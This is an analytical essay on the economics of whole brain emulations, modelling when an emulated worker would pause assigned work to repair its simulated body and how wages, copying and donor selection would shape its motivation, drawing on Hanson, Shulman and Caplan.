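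qntm's story "Lena" assumes that MMAcevedo can't check the date, that no law protects it, and that its users can restart it whenever they like. Mercator (2023), in *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective*, says qntm's original aim was to explore dehumanisation and automation, and qntm later published a post titled "'Lena' isn't about uploading". It would therefore be a mistake to read the story as a forecast, but its point about motivation is plausible: MMAcevedo works willingly as long as it believes that the work gives it something it wants.

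### Which aims are reasons to work?

Suppose an emulation earns a wage and can spend it as it likes. The table sorts its aims, including a better body, by whether its assigned work would advance them or pursuing them would take time from that work.

| Aim | Does assigned work advance it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Continued running | Yes | Wages pay for computing |
| Repaying its debts | Yes | Wages pay off the loan |
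| A tolerable speed | Yes | Wages pay for suitable hardware |
| A backup | Mostly | Wages pay for storage, and arranging it takes little time |
| A place among its copies | Mostly | Good work can earn respect, unless the copies compete at something else |
| Family and friends | Partly | Wages pay for the connection, but visits take time |
| Protection from theft | Partly | Wages pay for specialists, but it has to decide whom to trust |
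| Legal standing | Little | Campaigning takes time, though wages could fund a lawyer |
| A better body | Little | Testing and adjustment take time, though wages could fund an engineer |

Five of the nine aims are mainly reasons to work. Even the last two need not keep an emulation from its job for long if it can hire help, as most people hire a lawyer when they need one instead of training to become one.

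All this depends on the emulation keeping some of what it earns. If its owner kept everything, work would pay for none of these things, and the emulation's main reason to work would be that the owner might otherwise switch it off. Refusing to work might then be a better way to get what it wanted. Durham's fifth Copy, which can't shut itself down, tries this when it tells Durham that it will cooperate only if he treats it as a colleague rather than "a piece of apparatus".

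## When does solving its own problem first pay, and for whom?

A better body could improve an emulation's work as well as its life. An emulated lawyer with a numb hand types slowly, and one that never feels rested probably misses things in contracts. If the lawyer stopped work to fix its body, its employer would lose some contracts now and gain some later. Whether the employer gained overall would depend mostly on how long the repair took and how long the emulation ran afterwards.

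### A six-month repair

A small model makes the trade-off exact. Its numbers are made up for illustration, since nobody knows how long such a repair would take (relearning to move might take months).

Suppose an emulation will run for T years. It produces *a* units of assigned work a year before the repair and *b* units a year after it. The repair takes R years, during which it does no assigned work. Without the repair, it produces *a*T in total. If it does the repair first, it produces *b*(T − R). Repairing first therefore gives more output when

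R < T(1 − *a*/*b*).

If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 1, the employer loses a fifth of the emulation's output to the poor body. The employer then gets more output by having the body repaired first if the repair takes less than a fifth of the emulation's run. For a six-month repair, the run must be longer than two and a half years.

An emulation that does the repair first takes two and a half years to catch up with one that skips it. After one year, the repaired emulation has produced 0.5 units and the other 0.8. After five years, the repaired emulation is ahead by 4.5 units to 4. A manager who compared them after one year would conclude that the repair had been a mistake.

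Companies face much the same choice when they decide whether to stop a machine for maintenance, and they often choose badly. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) concluded that most companies gain so little from well-known methods of improving their operations because of how a new improvement effort interacts with conditions inside the company, and that the choice of method has little to do with it. *The Capability Trap* describes a vicious circle, an idea that grew out of this work. Under pressure for quick results, people work harder and cut back on maintenance, improvement and learning. Performance then falls, which increases the pressure. One of its examples is the fatal collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minneapolis.

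An emulation's employer could fall into this trap if the emulation's condition worsened with neglect. Suppose an unrepaired emulation's output starts at 0.8 a year and falls steadily by 0.1 each year. The six-month repair then raises total output if the emulation runs for more than about 21 months, compared with 30 months if output stayed at 0.8.

### What the emulation gains

So far, the model counts only output. The emulation would also care about how it feels. Suppose it keeps a share *s* of what it produces, and that being comfortable is worth *v* a year to it once the repair is done, measured in the same units as output. It prefers to repair first when

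R < T(1 − *sa*/(*sb* + *v*)).

Suppose *s* is 0.5, *v* is 0.3 and T is two and a half years. The employer, who keeps the other half of the output, still accepts a repair that takes up to six months, while the emulation wants one that takes up to 15 months. The table shows what each gains or loses compared with no repair.

| Length of repair | Total output | Employer | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
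| No repair | 2.00 | – | – |
| 3 months | 2.25 | +0.125 | +0.8 |
| 6 months | 2.00 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 9 months | 1.75 | −0.125 | +0.4 |
| 12 months | 1.50 | −0.25 | +0.2 |
| 15 months | 1.25 | −0.375 | 0 |
| 18 months | 1.00 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

The employer and the emulation both favour a repair that takes three months and reject one that takes 18. They disagree only about repairs that take between six and 15 months, so Dirk's objection applies only in that range.

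Even there, a bargain is sometimes possible. A nine-month repair costs the employer 0.125 and gives the emulation 0.4, so the emulation could accept lower pay afterwards and both would be better off. An emulation on a subsistence wage, though, would have no pay to give up. A 12-month repair costs the employer more than it gives the emulation, so the employer could pay the emulation to go without.

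The range of disagreement depends on what the repair does. If it adds nothing to the emulation's comfort, the employer and the emulation always agree. If it adds only comfort, the employer objects to every repair the emulation would want. For example, restoring the taste of food might leave the lawyer's output at 1 unit a year. The employer would then accept no delay, while the emulation would want the repair even if it took up to 11 months.

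An emulation is also more willing to repair its own body before working when it keeps less of its output, because it loses less by not working. If it keeps only a tenth, it will accept a repair that takes up to 24 months, instead of 15. If its owner takes everything, it prefers any repair that it will live to enjoy.

### One repair for a thousand copies

Copying changes the employer's calculation far more than any of this. Suppose one emulation spends six months on the repair and gives up 0.4 units of output. Its makers then start 1,000 copies from the repaired state and run each for a year. Together the copies produce 1,000 units instead of 800, and this gain of 200 units is 500 times what the first emulation gave up.

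By the same arithmetic, one emulation could spend 250 years of its own time on the repair before the lost work matched the gain. No employer would wait 250 years, but a fast emulation could finish sooner, or several copies could divide the work. Delay also reduces the gain. If the other 999 copies started work at once and received the repair six months later, the gain would be about 100 units instead of 200.

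AI developers already spend money on this principle. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* points out that developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of graphics chips, although each running copy needs only a few dozen. Nobody could justify spending that much to train one human. A developer with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies and train a better model, so output should more than double if prices hold steady. Similarly, harder repairs could be worthwhile for a larger family of copies, though the employer would stop benefiting once the body no longer hindered the work.

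Whoever pays for the repair has to get the money back. Hanson compared training uploads to developing software, which companies sell for well above the cost of making another copy in order to recover the cost of development. He thought some copy families might decide centrally how many copies to make, to stop prices from falling too far. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that if emulations improved at great expense copied themselves as much as they could, wages would quickly fall to subsistence and whoever paid for the improvement would capture little of the benefit. An employer that pays for the repair and runs all 1,000 copies itself avoids this problem because it keeps the extra output.

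Better software for taste could be installed in any copy with a compatible body, but a relearned skill such as walking passes only to copies made afterwards. Hanson warns in *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to Shulman, that once copies have adapted to different tasks, there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A family that sends copies to different jobs before repairing one of them may therefore have to choose between the repaired body and the skills the others have learned. This is a good reason to do the slow, learned parts of the repair before making many copies.

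### Copies made for a week

Many copies might not exist long enough to benefit from fixing their own problems. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs", to do most of the work. An employer creates a spur at the start of a workday and ends or retires it by the close, and many tasks take it only an hour. Hanson estimates that this cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but the employer loses whatever the copy learns. Shulman describes a similar scheme in which the employer saves an emulation at its most alert, starts a fresh copy from that state for each short job, and deletes the copy when it finishes.

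With the same numbers as before, a copy that runs for a week would make up the time spent on a repair only if the repair took less than 1.4 days. For a copy that runs for an hour, the limit is 12 minutes, which is enough time to ask for larger text or a different chair. A six-month repair would take far longer than either copy runs. Even counting its own comfort, the week-long copy would want to spend at most three and a half days on a repair.

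People seem to respond to a short future as the model predicts. In *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) compared people who started with the same risk of Huntington disease, an inherited brain disorder that shortens life. Those who turned out to have the mutation completed less education and job training than those who did not. The researchers estimated an elasticity of about 1.0, meaning that a 10% shorter life expectancy goes with a college attendance rate about 10% lower. Training resembles a repair in that the time and effort come first and the benefit is spread over the remaining years. Early effects of the disease on thinking or mood could explain part of the difference, so the true response to a shorter life may be smaller.

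A week-long copy might still work on the repair if it thought of later copies as itself. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. This is some evidence that people could come to identify with a copy, although the survey didn't ask about copies that exist at the same time. Someone who identified with a whole family of copies could think it worthwhile to spend a week working on the family's body.

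Whoever chooses the saved state has a much stronger reason to fix the same defect. An employer that starts 1,000 week-long copies every week loses 200 units a year to it, even though each copy has the defect for only a week. The employer should therefore repair the saved state before using it, or pay a longer-lived copy to do so.

### Leaving it to another copy

Suppose copies run for a year and a shareable repair takes four months. Using the same values for pay and comfort, a copy that does the repair ends the year with 0.53 units, while every copy ends with 0.40 if nobody does it. If another copy does it, the rest work without it for four months, then receive it and end with 0.67. So each copy would rather do the repair than go without, but would most like another copy to do it.

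The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this a volunteer's dilemma in 1985. Adding copies makes the repair less likely to happen, even though its total value rises. If the copies decide independently, and each volunteers just often enough that the others have no reason to change their minds, two copies will both hold back 25% of the time, and 1,000 copies will all hold back about 50% of the time.

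However, newly made copies that started in the same state and saw the same things would probably all make the same decision. Either none would start the repair, or a thousand copies would start it at once and 999 would waste their effort. As their experiences diverged, they would become more like ordinary colleagues who each assume that someone else has reported a problem.

Shulman's account suggests a remedy, which is for the copies to care equally about one another. An emulation that expects to be copied, and cares equally about all its future copies, will want this. Such a copy would readily volunteer, since it would give up 0.13 units of pay for a benefit of 0.27 to each of the other 999. But the copies would still need a way to decide which of them should start. In his reply, Hanson points out that even creatures with identical values can coordinate poorly, and argues that contracts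 and property rights can achieve most of what Shulman wants from shared values.

Hanson notes that emulations have an advantage here because they can agree to terms before the copies exist. The original could agree that copy number one will do the repair and that the others will compensate it. To make up the lost 0.13 units, each of the other 999 would contribute only about 16 minutes' worth of output from a 2,000-hour working year. They would refuse only if they distrusted the arrangement or had no control over their pay.

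### Buying the repair

The copy family might do better to buy the repair from someone else. Few workers who need reading glasses stop work to learn to make them. Ready-made pairs cost less than a dollar to manufacture, according to *Up close and visible*, an overview of presbyopia (age-related loss of near vision).

In *The effect on income of providing near vision correction to workers*, Sehrin, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested how such glasses affect earnings. They recruited 824 people with presbyopia, including weavers, farmers and shopkeepers, in 59 villages in Bangladesh. They gave free glasses to about half of them at once and to the rest eight months later. Both groups began with a median income of $35.30 a month. After eight months, the median was $47.10 among those with glasses and unchanged among the others, a difference of 33.4%. People reported their own incomes and knew whether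 they had received glasses, so the true effect could be smaller. Sehrin and colleagues also cite an earlier trial in which glasses raised the productivity of tea pickers in Assam by 21.7%, close to the 25% increase in output that the model assumes from the repair.

Getting glasses took the wearer almost no time. Staff with three days' training checked people's eyes and chose the lenses. In the model, a remedy that takes half a day to get is worth the time for any emulation that will run for more than two and a half days, so even the week-long copy should get it.

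But even a cheap remedy may not reach those who need it. Sehrin and colleagues report that, in the most recent data, only 3.2% of people with presbyopia in Bangladesh had any correction. Many emulations could also go without a remedy if they had no money of their own and their employers underestimated how much the defect cost.

An outside firm could also spread its costs over many copy families, especially when fixing defects that all emulations share, such as tasteless food. Shulman expects some improvements to depend on the peculiarities of one mind and others to work for unrelated emulations. If one donor's brain responded oddly to simulated hormones, an outside firm would have few customers for the solution beyond that donor's copy family, whose members would also be the obvious test subjects. The firm could hire one of them for the tests while the rest kept working.

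### Repairs that go wrong

The model assumes everyone knows how long the repair will take. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to take two months or ten, and that the emulation will run for 30 months. An emulation that always finishes the repair produces an average of 24 months' worth of full output, the same as if it never attempted the repair. If it gives up when the repair isn't finished after two months, the average rises to 25.2 months' worth. An employer should therefore be more willing to allow a short attempt than to let the emulation work until the repair is finished.

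The employer and the emulation could agree at the outset but disagree two months later if the attempt failed. With eight months of repair left and 28 months to run, the employer would want to stop, but the emulation would want to continue because it would accept up to 14 months of repair.

The model also leaves out partial repairs. Suppose one month's work would recover half the lost output, and the other half would take five more months. Stopping after the first month gives 26.1 months' worth of output, compared with 24 for either the full repair or none, so the employer would want to stop there. If each stage also restored half of the emulation's comfort, the emulation would want to finish the repair. They would disagree less if the emulation could do the rest in whatever spare time it had.

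A poorly simulated body would probably slow down the repair as well as the assigned work. If an emulation has lost a fifth of its productivity, a repair that would take a healthy emulation six months takes seven and a half, and the emulation has to run for more than three years to make up the lost work. Self-repair is therefore most worthwhile for defects of moderate severity. Over a 30-month run, an emulation that has lost a fifth of its productivity can at least break even on a repair that would take a healthy one up to 4.8 months. If it has lost half, the limit rises to 7.5 months. If it has lost nine-tenths, the limit falls to 2.7 months, because it would gain a lot from the repair but can barely do the work. The most disabled emulations therefore have the strongest reason to get help from someone else.

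Finally, the repair might never end. Each improvement to a simulated body could draw attention to the next thing wrong with it, and people often underestimate how long their own projects will take. For example, an emulation starting a 30-month run might always believe it is six months from finishing, with an employer who is only just willing to let it try. It keeps going for 18 months, until too little time remains for another six months of repair to seem worthwhile. It then returns to its contracts in its original body with a year left, so over the whole run it produces 40% of what it would have produced if it had never tried.

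## Would low wages and selection produce emulations that put work first?

The repair model let an emulation stop earning for months while someone else paid for its computer. Hanson expects few emulations to have that support. He thinks copying would push wages down until most emulations could barely pay for the hardware they ran on, and that investors would choose donors willing to work hard for low pay. Emulations would then put their assigned work first, partly because they had no time for anything else and partly because they wanted to.

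The argument about wages is stronger than the one about selection, because low wages would leave almost any kind of mind little free time. But wages would fall that low only if many emulations competed for the same jobs. The first generation of emulations might be well paid, and it would exist before anyone had done much selecting.

### One lawyer, copied many times

In Hanson's example, an emulated contract lawyer accepts any offer to copy her if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. If lawyers earn $100,000 a year and she would settle for $30,000, she accepts the first offer and many after it. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the wage, and she stops accepting when it reaches $30,000.

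Even if most lawyers refused to be copied for such low pay, wages would still fall, because copies of one willing lawyer could fill every vacancy. Hanson concludes that the wage would soon approach the lowest that any one capable lawyer would accept, and that a large share of all lawyers would be copies of that person. Ordinary population growth adds lawyers far more slowly, since a child takes decades to become one and may not want to.

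Hanson later gave Gizmodo a formula for the wage in each type of job. It adds the hardware cost, the training cost divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete. For example, if hardware costs $10,000 a year and training costs $1 million, a single emulation with a ten-year career has to earn $110,000 a year to cover both. If 1,000 copies share the training cost, each has to earn only $10,100 a year.

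Early wages could stay high until at least two emulated competitors offer the same work. In a passage quoted by the economist Bryan Caplan on the economics website Econlib, *The Age of Em* assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves and that they haven't organised to avoid competing. If all the emulated lawyers were copies of one person and had only human rivals, they could charge just slightly less than the humans do. Hanson expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time there are 1,000 scans and 1,000 useful adjustments to emulated minds. Talent would bring little extra pay, because a brilliant lawyer is as easy to copy as a mediocre one.

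The 1994 essay describes two ways the fall in wages could end. Wages could reach subsistence, where any further cut would harm an emulation's work so much that it could no longer cover its costs. Or they could stop falling earlier because almost no capable emulation thought a copy worth making at that wage. Hanson admits that wages would stop above subsistence if people's values stayed as they are, since few people who would make productive emulations would work for subsistence pay today. His argument therefore needs selection to bring wages down to subsistence.

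### How low pay uses up free time

A standard model from labour economics shows how quickly free time could disappear. Let *c* be the least that an emulation must spend to keep running, and *w* what it would earn by working every waking hour. It cares about spending above this floor, with a weight of *k*, and about free time, with a weight of 1 − *k*. It then chooses *h*, the share of its waking time that it works, to make

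(*wh* − *c*)^*k* × (1 − *h*)^(1 − *k*)

as large as possible. The best choice is

*h* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*/*w*.

The emulation first works long enough to cover its running costs, which takes *c*/*w* of its time. It then spends a share *k* of the remaining time earning more and keeps the rest free.

People with jobs work 43 hours a week on average, according to the IMF's *How Much Does the World Work?* (2026). That is 38% of the 112 waking hours in a week, assuming eight hours of sleep a night. Someone paid far above the floor works a share close to *k*, so 0.4 is a reasonable value of *k* for an ordinary worker. The last column of the table uses 0.1, for an emulation that cares much more about time for its own project.

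| Earnings from full-time work | Free time, *k* = 0.4 | Free hours a week, *k* = 0.4 | Free time, *k* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10*c* | 54% | 60 | 81% |
| 4*c* | 45% | 50 | 68% |
| 2*c* | 30% | 34 | 45% |
| 1.5*c* | 20% | 22 | 30% |
| 1.1*c* | 5% | 6 | 8% |
| 1.01*c* | 0.6% | 0.7 | 0.9% |

At ten times the floor, one emulation works 46% of the time and the other 19%. At 1.1 times the floor, both work more than 90% of the time, whatever they would prefer, because earning enough to pay for their computers takes most of the week. Even Dirk's emulation, which has all its human desires and longs for a body, would spend nearly every waking hour on contracts.

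Low pay also leaves an emulation little money to hire help. If *k* is 0.4, cutting full-time earnings from 10*c* to 1.1*c* reduces spending above the floor from 3.6*c* to 0.04*c*. At the lower wage, an emulation couldn't pay an engineer to fix its sense of taste, and would have about 50 minutes a day to do it itself if it gave up all other leisure.

In the model, free time depends heavily on how close wages are to the floor. Reviewing Hanson's book, Peter McCluskey asked whether wages "somewhat close" to subsistence meant 50% above it or 1%, and thought the book hinted at 50%. In the model, wages 50% above subsistence leave 22 hours a week free, and wages 1% above it leave about 40 minutes. Hanson suggests that emulations might work 12 hours a day. If they did so every day, they would have 28 hours a week left, enough for a serious hobby. That corresponds to full-time earnings of about 1.7*c*.

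### Is the floor real?

Hanson's own model, in a footnote to the 1994 essay, has no floor, so people work the same share of their time at any wage. An emulation with a *k* of 0.4 would keep 60% of its time free however little it earned. Hanson used the model to explain why leisure has changed so little as people have become richer.

Modern data mostly support the version of the model without a floor. Gethin and Saez (2026), the source of the 43-hour figure, found no evidence that people of prime working age work less as their countries develop. However, this stable total combines a fall in men's hours with a rise in women's, according to NBER's *Variation in Working Hours Across Countries and Over Time*. Older data fit the version with a floor better. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, as Hanson notes in *Caplan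 on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias. The model gives those hours if full-time work earned two to three times the floor.

An emulation would probably be less able than a person to reduce its work by living on less. A poor person can eat less, share a room or move in with relatives. An emulation could cut its costs by running more slowly, but it would earn proportionately less, so it would still have to work the same share of its own time. If someone else guaranteed its computer bill, though, the emulation could ignore *c* when deciding how much to work. It would then keep most of its time free, as in Hanson's footnote, unless whoever paid the bill set conditions.

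The model also assumes that the last hour of the week is as productive as the first. John Pencavel's 2014 study of British munitions workers in the First World War found that people who worked 70 hours a week produced little more than people who worked 56. Emulations could avoid some physical fatigue, but according to a passage from *The Age of Em* quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, they would still need breaks for about a tenth of the workday. That is more than the 5% of free time the model leaves at 1.1*c*. An emulation at that wage might spend all its free time recovering and have none left for a project.

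### Choosing donors from a crowd

In the argument so far, emulations work long hours because they have to. In *Are Workaholics Human?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that they would also be willing to. The makers of the first generation could choose from all of humanity, and would pick very productive people who were prepared to work very hard. The resulting emulations would take little more time off than they needed for rest. He thought their lives would usually be at least half as worth living as the average person's, and often far more.

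Selection can achieve more when there are more candidates. If willingness to work follows a bell curve, the most willing of 100 people is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, the most willing of 1,000 about 3.2, and the most willing of a million about 4.9. (A standard deviation measures how widely a trait varies, and about two-thirds of people are within one of the average.) For comparison, a man in the United States who was 3.2 standard deviations above average in height would be about six feet six.

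But investors can measure this willingness only in a person with a body. That person may work hard partly because of good health, coffee, an admiring boss or a family to support. An emulation would have a copy of the donor's brain but might have none of these, so the most willing donor wouldn't necessarily make the most willing emulation.

Nobody knows how closely an emulation's willingness to work would match its donor's. If the correlation were 0.3, the emulation would on average keep 30% of the donor's advantage. Choosing the most willing of 100 volunteers would then produce an emulation about 0.75 standard deviations more willing to work than an emulation of a randomly chosen volunteer. It would still have about a one in five chance of being less willing than average. If the investors gave ability and willingness equal weight, and the two were uncorrelated, the expected gain in willingness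 would fall to about 0.5 standard deviations.

Testing the emulations themselves would require far fewer candidates than interviewing donors. If interview results have a correlation of 0.3 with an emulation's willingness to work, picking the best of a million donors gives an expected gain in willingness of about 1.46 standard deviations. Scanning ten donors at random, running all ten emulations and keeping the most willing gives 1.54, provided the test is accurate. But early scans would destroy the brain, and few people would give theirs up for a one in ten chance of employment.

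### Copying the most willing

Once several emulations are running, the ones that accept low wages and long hours can multiply. Suppose one family of copies doubles in each round of copying while another, which takes more time off, grows by half. If they start at the same size, the first makes up 95% of the total after ten rounds. If the first starts as one emulation in a thousand, it needs about 24 rounds to reach half of the total.

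This could happen much faster than a change in human character, because a copy starts with its parent's values, whereas children often disagree with their parents. Hanson also expects investors to speed it up by lending to the few capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", since they would be the most likely to repay. He concludes that most emulations would eventually descend from a handful of people. In *The Age of Em*, he estimates that about 1,000 copy families would earn most of the wages, and compares their members to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists.

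Some projects would survive selection. In the 1994 essay, Hanson expects selection to favour whatever brings a copy family the greatest long-term financial return, including investments in skills and even in leisure, and to eliminate "frills" that don't pay for themselves. A family that repaired its numb hands would therefore do better than one that ignored them, while a family that spent months on the taste of food would slowly fall behind. Selection would therefore bring an emulation's choices closer to its employer's.

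The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander expects employers to go further and alter the minds themselves. In passages that Hanson quotes in *Alexander on Age of Em*, Alexander predicts that they would suppress sexual desire almost immediately and combine this with stimulants until emulations thought only about the task in front of them. Hanson replied that breaks raise productivity for reasons that don't seem to depend much on motivation, that a wandering mind can notice hidden problems, and that workers who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to those who build good relationships. Hanson may be right about managers and lawyers, but a copy that checks invoices for an hour would gain little from building relationships at work.

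### Somebody has to be first

As dirk pointed out, the first emulations would exist before any of this selection. They probably wouldn't be copies of ordinary people, though dirk expected that. In *The Future of Slavery*, another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects the first donors to be high-earning volunteers at the peak of their careers. But the 1994 essay allows that many could be cryonics patients, people who had their bodies frozen after death in the hope of being revived, if permission to experiment on their brains were easier to get. The makers would then have to choose from the people who had been frozen, and might care more about how well a brain was preserved than how hard its owner had worked.

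Even living volunteers would be unusual, because people would agree to a destructive scan only if they were terminally ill or very enthusiastic about becoming emulations. The enthusiasts could help dirk's case, since they might find their own simulated bodies more interesting than any other problem. Employers would consider this a distraction, but researchers who wanted to improve the simulated body might choose these emulations because of it.

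Selection can still be useful when there are few emulations. If one of the first ten were content to work as a contract lawyer, its makers could copy it and leave the other nine to their own projects. Dirk's objection therefore holds only if it applies to nearly every early donor, which becomes less likely with each new scan.

### Why do workaholics work?

A person can work 80 hours a week for reasons an employer would rather not copy. Commenters on Overcoming Bias suggested that workaholics might be chasing status or working to cope with distress. One commenter attributed the productivity of the 1950s and 1960s to traumatised veterans. Another asked for evidence, but nobody provided any.

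Research on workaholism supports the worry about distress, at least for some hard workers. The psychologists Janet Spence and Ann Robbins proposed in 1992 that people who feel driven to work but don't enjoy it differ from those who enjoy it without feeling driven. Malissa Clark and colleagues found in a 2016 review of many studies that workaholism was associated with perfectionism, burnout and conflict between work and home. In a survey of more than 16,000 working Norwegians, reported the same year by Cecilie Andreassen and colleagues, symptoms of anxiety and depression were roughly three times as common among workaholics as among others. These studies can't show whether distress leads people to overwork or the reverse.

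Ilona van Beek and colleagues found in 2011 that workaholics tended to work for other people's approval or to avoid guilt, whereas people who were absorbed in their jobs worked because they found them interesting or worthwhile. An emulation among a million equally good copies might get little approval, but it could still find contract law interesting. Investors would therefore do better to look for people who enjoy their work than for workaholics, and psychologists' questionnaires can already partly distinguish the two.

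Hours alone would also be a poor guide because a compulsive worker need not care whose work it is, and could spend 80 hours a week simulating a body for itself. In his reply to Alexander, Hanson calls him exactly the sort of person an emulation economy would want to copy, because he holds a demanding full-time job as a psychiatrist and still finds time to write long, careful essays. But no employer assigned him the essays. Many of the most productive people have projects of their own, and someone choosing donors for their energy would tend to copy their commitment to those projects too.

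Working very long hours leaves less time for projects. Hanson found little academic research on what people give up when they work 80 or more hours a week, so he asked readers of Overcoming Bias for their own stories. This gap matters because people who give up hobbies first would make very different emulations from people who give up sleep.

### Would employers choose docile people?

Caplan thinks Hanson has underestimated how far selection would go. On Econlib, he asks why employers who can copy a tiny, hand-picked sample of humanity wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, who have little personal life and serve without complaint. Caplan (2016) adds that humans would control whose brains to copy, and that docile emulations would give them little reason to fear a rebellion. In another Econlib post (2016), he argues that docile workers are more profitable because their owners needn't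 spend money forcing them to obey. The dispute is partly about slavery, but the claim about docility also applies to paid workers.

If Caplan is right, emulations would almost never put their own projects first. Hanson doubts that he is. Within the standard five-factor model of personality, Hanson places docility in a cluster of traits called passivity. According to his *The Future of Slavery*, passivity is most strongly associated with neuroticism, which makes people less productive, but also with agreeableness, which helps in most jobs, and with low openness, whose effect depends on the job. He also found no sign that employers today put much emphasis on docility.

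This is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone choosing from many people can find rare combinations of traits. If docility and ability were unrelated, the person with the highest combined score out of 1,000, counting both traits equally, would be about 2.3 standard deviations above average on each. With a mild negative correlation of −0.3, the figure would still be 1.9. People who are both able and docile would be fairly easy to find, so the disagreement is about whether employers would want them.

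For some jobs, low wages and selection wouldn't produce emulations that put work first. One reader on Overcoming Bias pointed out that a docile worker is less likely to offer useful criticism or make a correct decision that the boss might dislike. Emulations' speed would also make them hard to supervise. In a comment on Caplan's post, McCluskey noted that if a human owner checked on a typical emulation once a day, the emulation would live through three or four years between checks. To do anything useful in that time, it would need a good deal of initiative, which it could also use to solve its own problems. An emulated supervisor could check more often, but somebody would then have to trust the supervisor.

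The same reader on Overcoming Bias also asked why docile workers' wages would stay low. If these workers were as valuable as Caplan thinks, rival firms would bid for them until their pay matched their output. Today's highest earners would then include the most docile people, but high earners don't seem especially docile. Caplan could answer that today's firms value docility less because their workers can quit. But the reader's objection has some force for the first generation of emulations, because employers would have little to judge them by except success in ordinary jobs.

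Volunteers would also have a say in the terms they work under. In *Imagine A Mars Boom*, Hanson imagines a thousand superb workers who must agree to a one-way trip to Mars. He thinks firms would have to offer them good terms, because the best people would refuse to go if they expected servitude. Becoming an emulation is similarly irreversible if scanning destroys the brain. The analogy is much weaker if the donor survives the scan, as one of his readers objected, because the person who agrees to it no longer has to live with the consequences.

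Hanson forecasts emulations that are somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today, but still recognisably human. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he observes that workers in rich countries already accept far more ranking and control at work than foragers would have. His forecast seems more plausible than Caplan's robot-like emulations for complex work, but less so for short, routine tasks. Docility could also harm an employer, because a very docile emulation might never mention its numb hand, and the employer would lose a fifth of the emulation's output without knowing why.

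### How wages would change over time

An early emulation might earn less than it cost to run. It might need about six supercomputers to run at normal speed, each costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and no lawyer earns enough to afford them. Its backers would have to pay, so low wages would not pressure it to work. They would probably also see it as a research subject, and might be delighted if it took an interest in its own body.

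Cheaper hardware would then make emulations better off until competition lowered their wages. For example, an emulated lawyer could earn $200,000 a year by working every waking hour. Once its running costs fell to $190,000, it could cover them, but under the labour model only 3% of its time would be free. If running costs fell to $20,000 while there were still few rival emulations, 54% would be free. If copying then cut its full-time earnings to $22,000, that share would drop to 5%.

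An emulation would therefore have the most time for its own project in the middle period, when computing is cheap but good donors are scarce. That period might never arrive, because emulations will have no well-paid years if AI can review contracts for less than an emulation costs to run. Even if it does arrive, it could be short. Hanson expects copies to multiply as fast as investors can arrange loans, factories can build hardware and employers can absorb new workers. Wages would fall more slowly for physical work, because early emulations would lack good bodies and compete poorly for those jobs. Hanson thought janitors would be safe for longer than programmers.

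Selection for work would be weak in the same period. With 100 volunteers and a poor match between donor and emulation, the gain of 0.75 standard deviations would make the chosen emulation more willing to work than about three-quarters of unselected ones. It would be like a diligent colleague, and might still spend its weekends on something else. The extreme workers that *The Age of Em* describes would appear only after investors had tested many emulations and repeatedly copied the best.

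The early emulations would have the worst bodies, but also the most free time and the least reason to fear cheaper rivals. If one of them spent a few months fixing its body while its pay was high, the large families of copies that came later could start with the better body and would have less reason to want time off.

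## What could an employer do if an emulation preferred its own project?

An emulated lawyer who is good at reviewing contracts might rather spend six months restoring the taste of food. The employer could improve the simulated body for the lawyer, or pay the lawyer and give it time for the project. The employer could instead start every job from a copy saved when the lawyer felt willing to work, change what the lawyer wants, or threaten it.

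Threats and resets work best for short, routine jobs that are easy to check. A first-generation emulation would be too scarce and expensive to waste on those, so even an employer that cared only about output would usually do better to give it much of what it wants.

### Supplying the body

The employer could hire engineers to improve the lawyer's simulated body, which would remove the lawyer's reason for the project. Simulating the body would cost very little compared with running the brain, so the main expense would be the engineers. They would still need some of the lawyer's time, because only the lawyer can report whether the soup has any taste.

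An employer could also be too generous. Under the labour model, an emulation keeps most of its time free if someone else has guaranteed its computing bill. If it also had an excellent body, it might stop reviewing contracts. The employer would therefore want it to have other reasons to earn money, such as paying for backups and holidays.

Using the body as a prize would be much more objectionable, because an employer that promises the taste of food after 10,000 contracts has a reason to keep food tasteless until then. Chomanski thinks competing institutions would protect emulations better than a single central one. Competition would help here because the employer couldn't hold back cheap improvements for long if the lawyer could move to another host or buy body software from an outside firm.

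### Pay and time off

A wage would let the lawyer hire its own engineer, and time off would let it do the repair itself. If the lawyer can't run faster than a person, one long break is better than a day off each week. With the repair model's numbers and a five-year run, taking the first six months off gives 4.5 units of output. Working on the repair one day a week gives only 4.1, because the repair takes two and a half years and the lawyer works in its poor body until then.

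An emulation running at 100 times the speed of a living brain would get through the six months in less than two days of outside time. It could do this over a weekend, and the lawyer's clients might never notice. Hanson expects the cost of hardware to rise roughly in proportion to speed, so this would cost about as much as running the emulation for six months at the speed of a living brain. That is 5% of a year's earnings if full-time earnings are ten times the running cost, and 45% if they are only 1.1 times the running cost. The earliest emulations might run too slowly to have this option.

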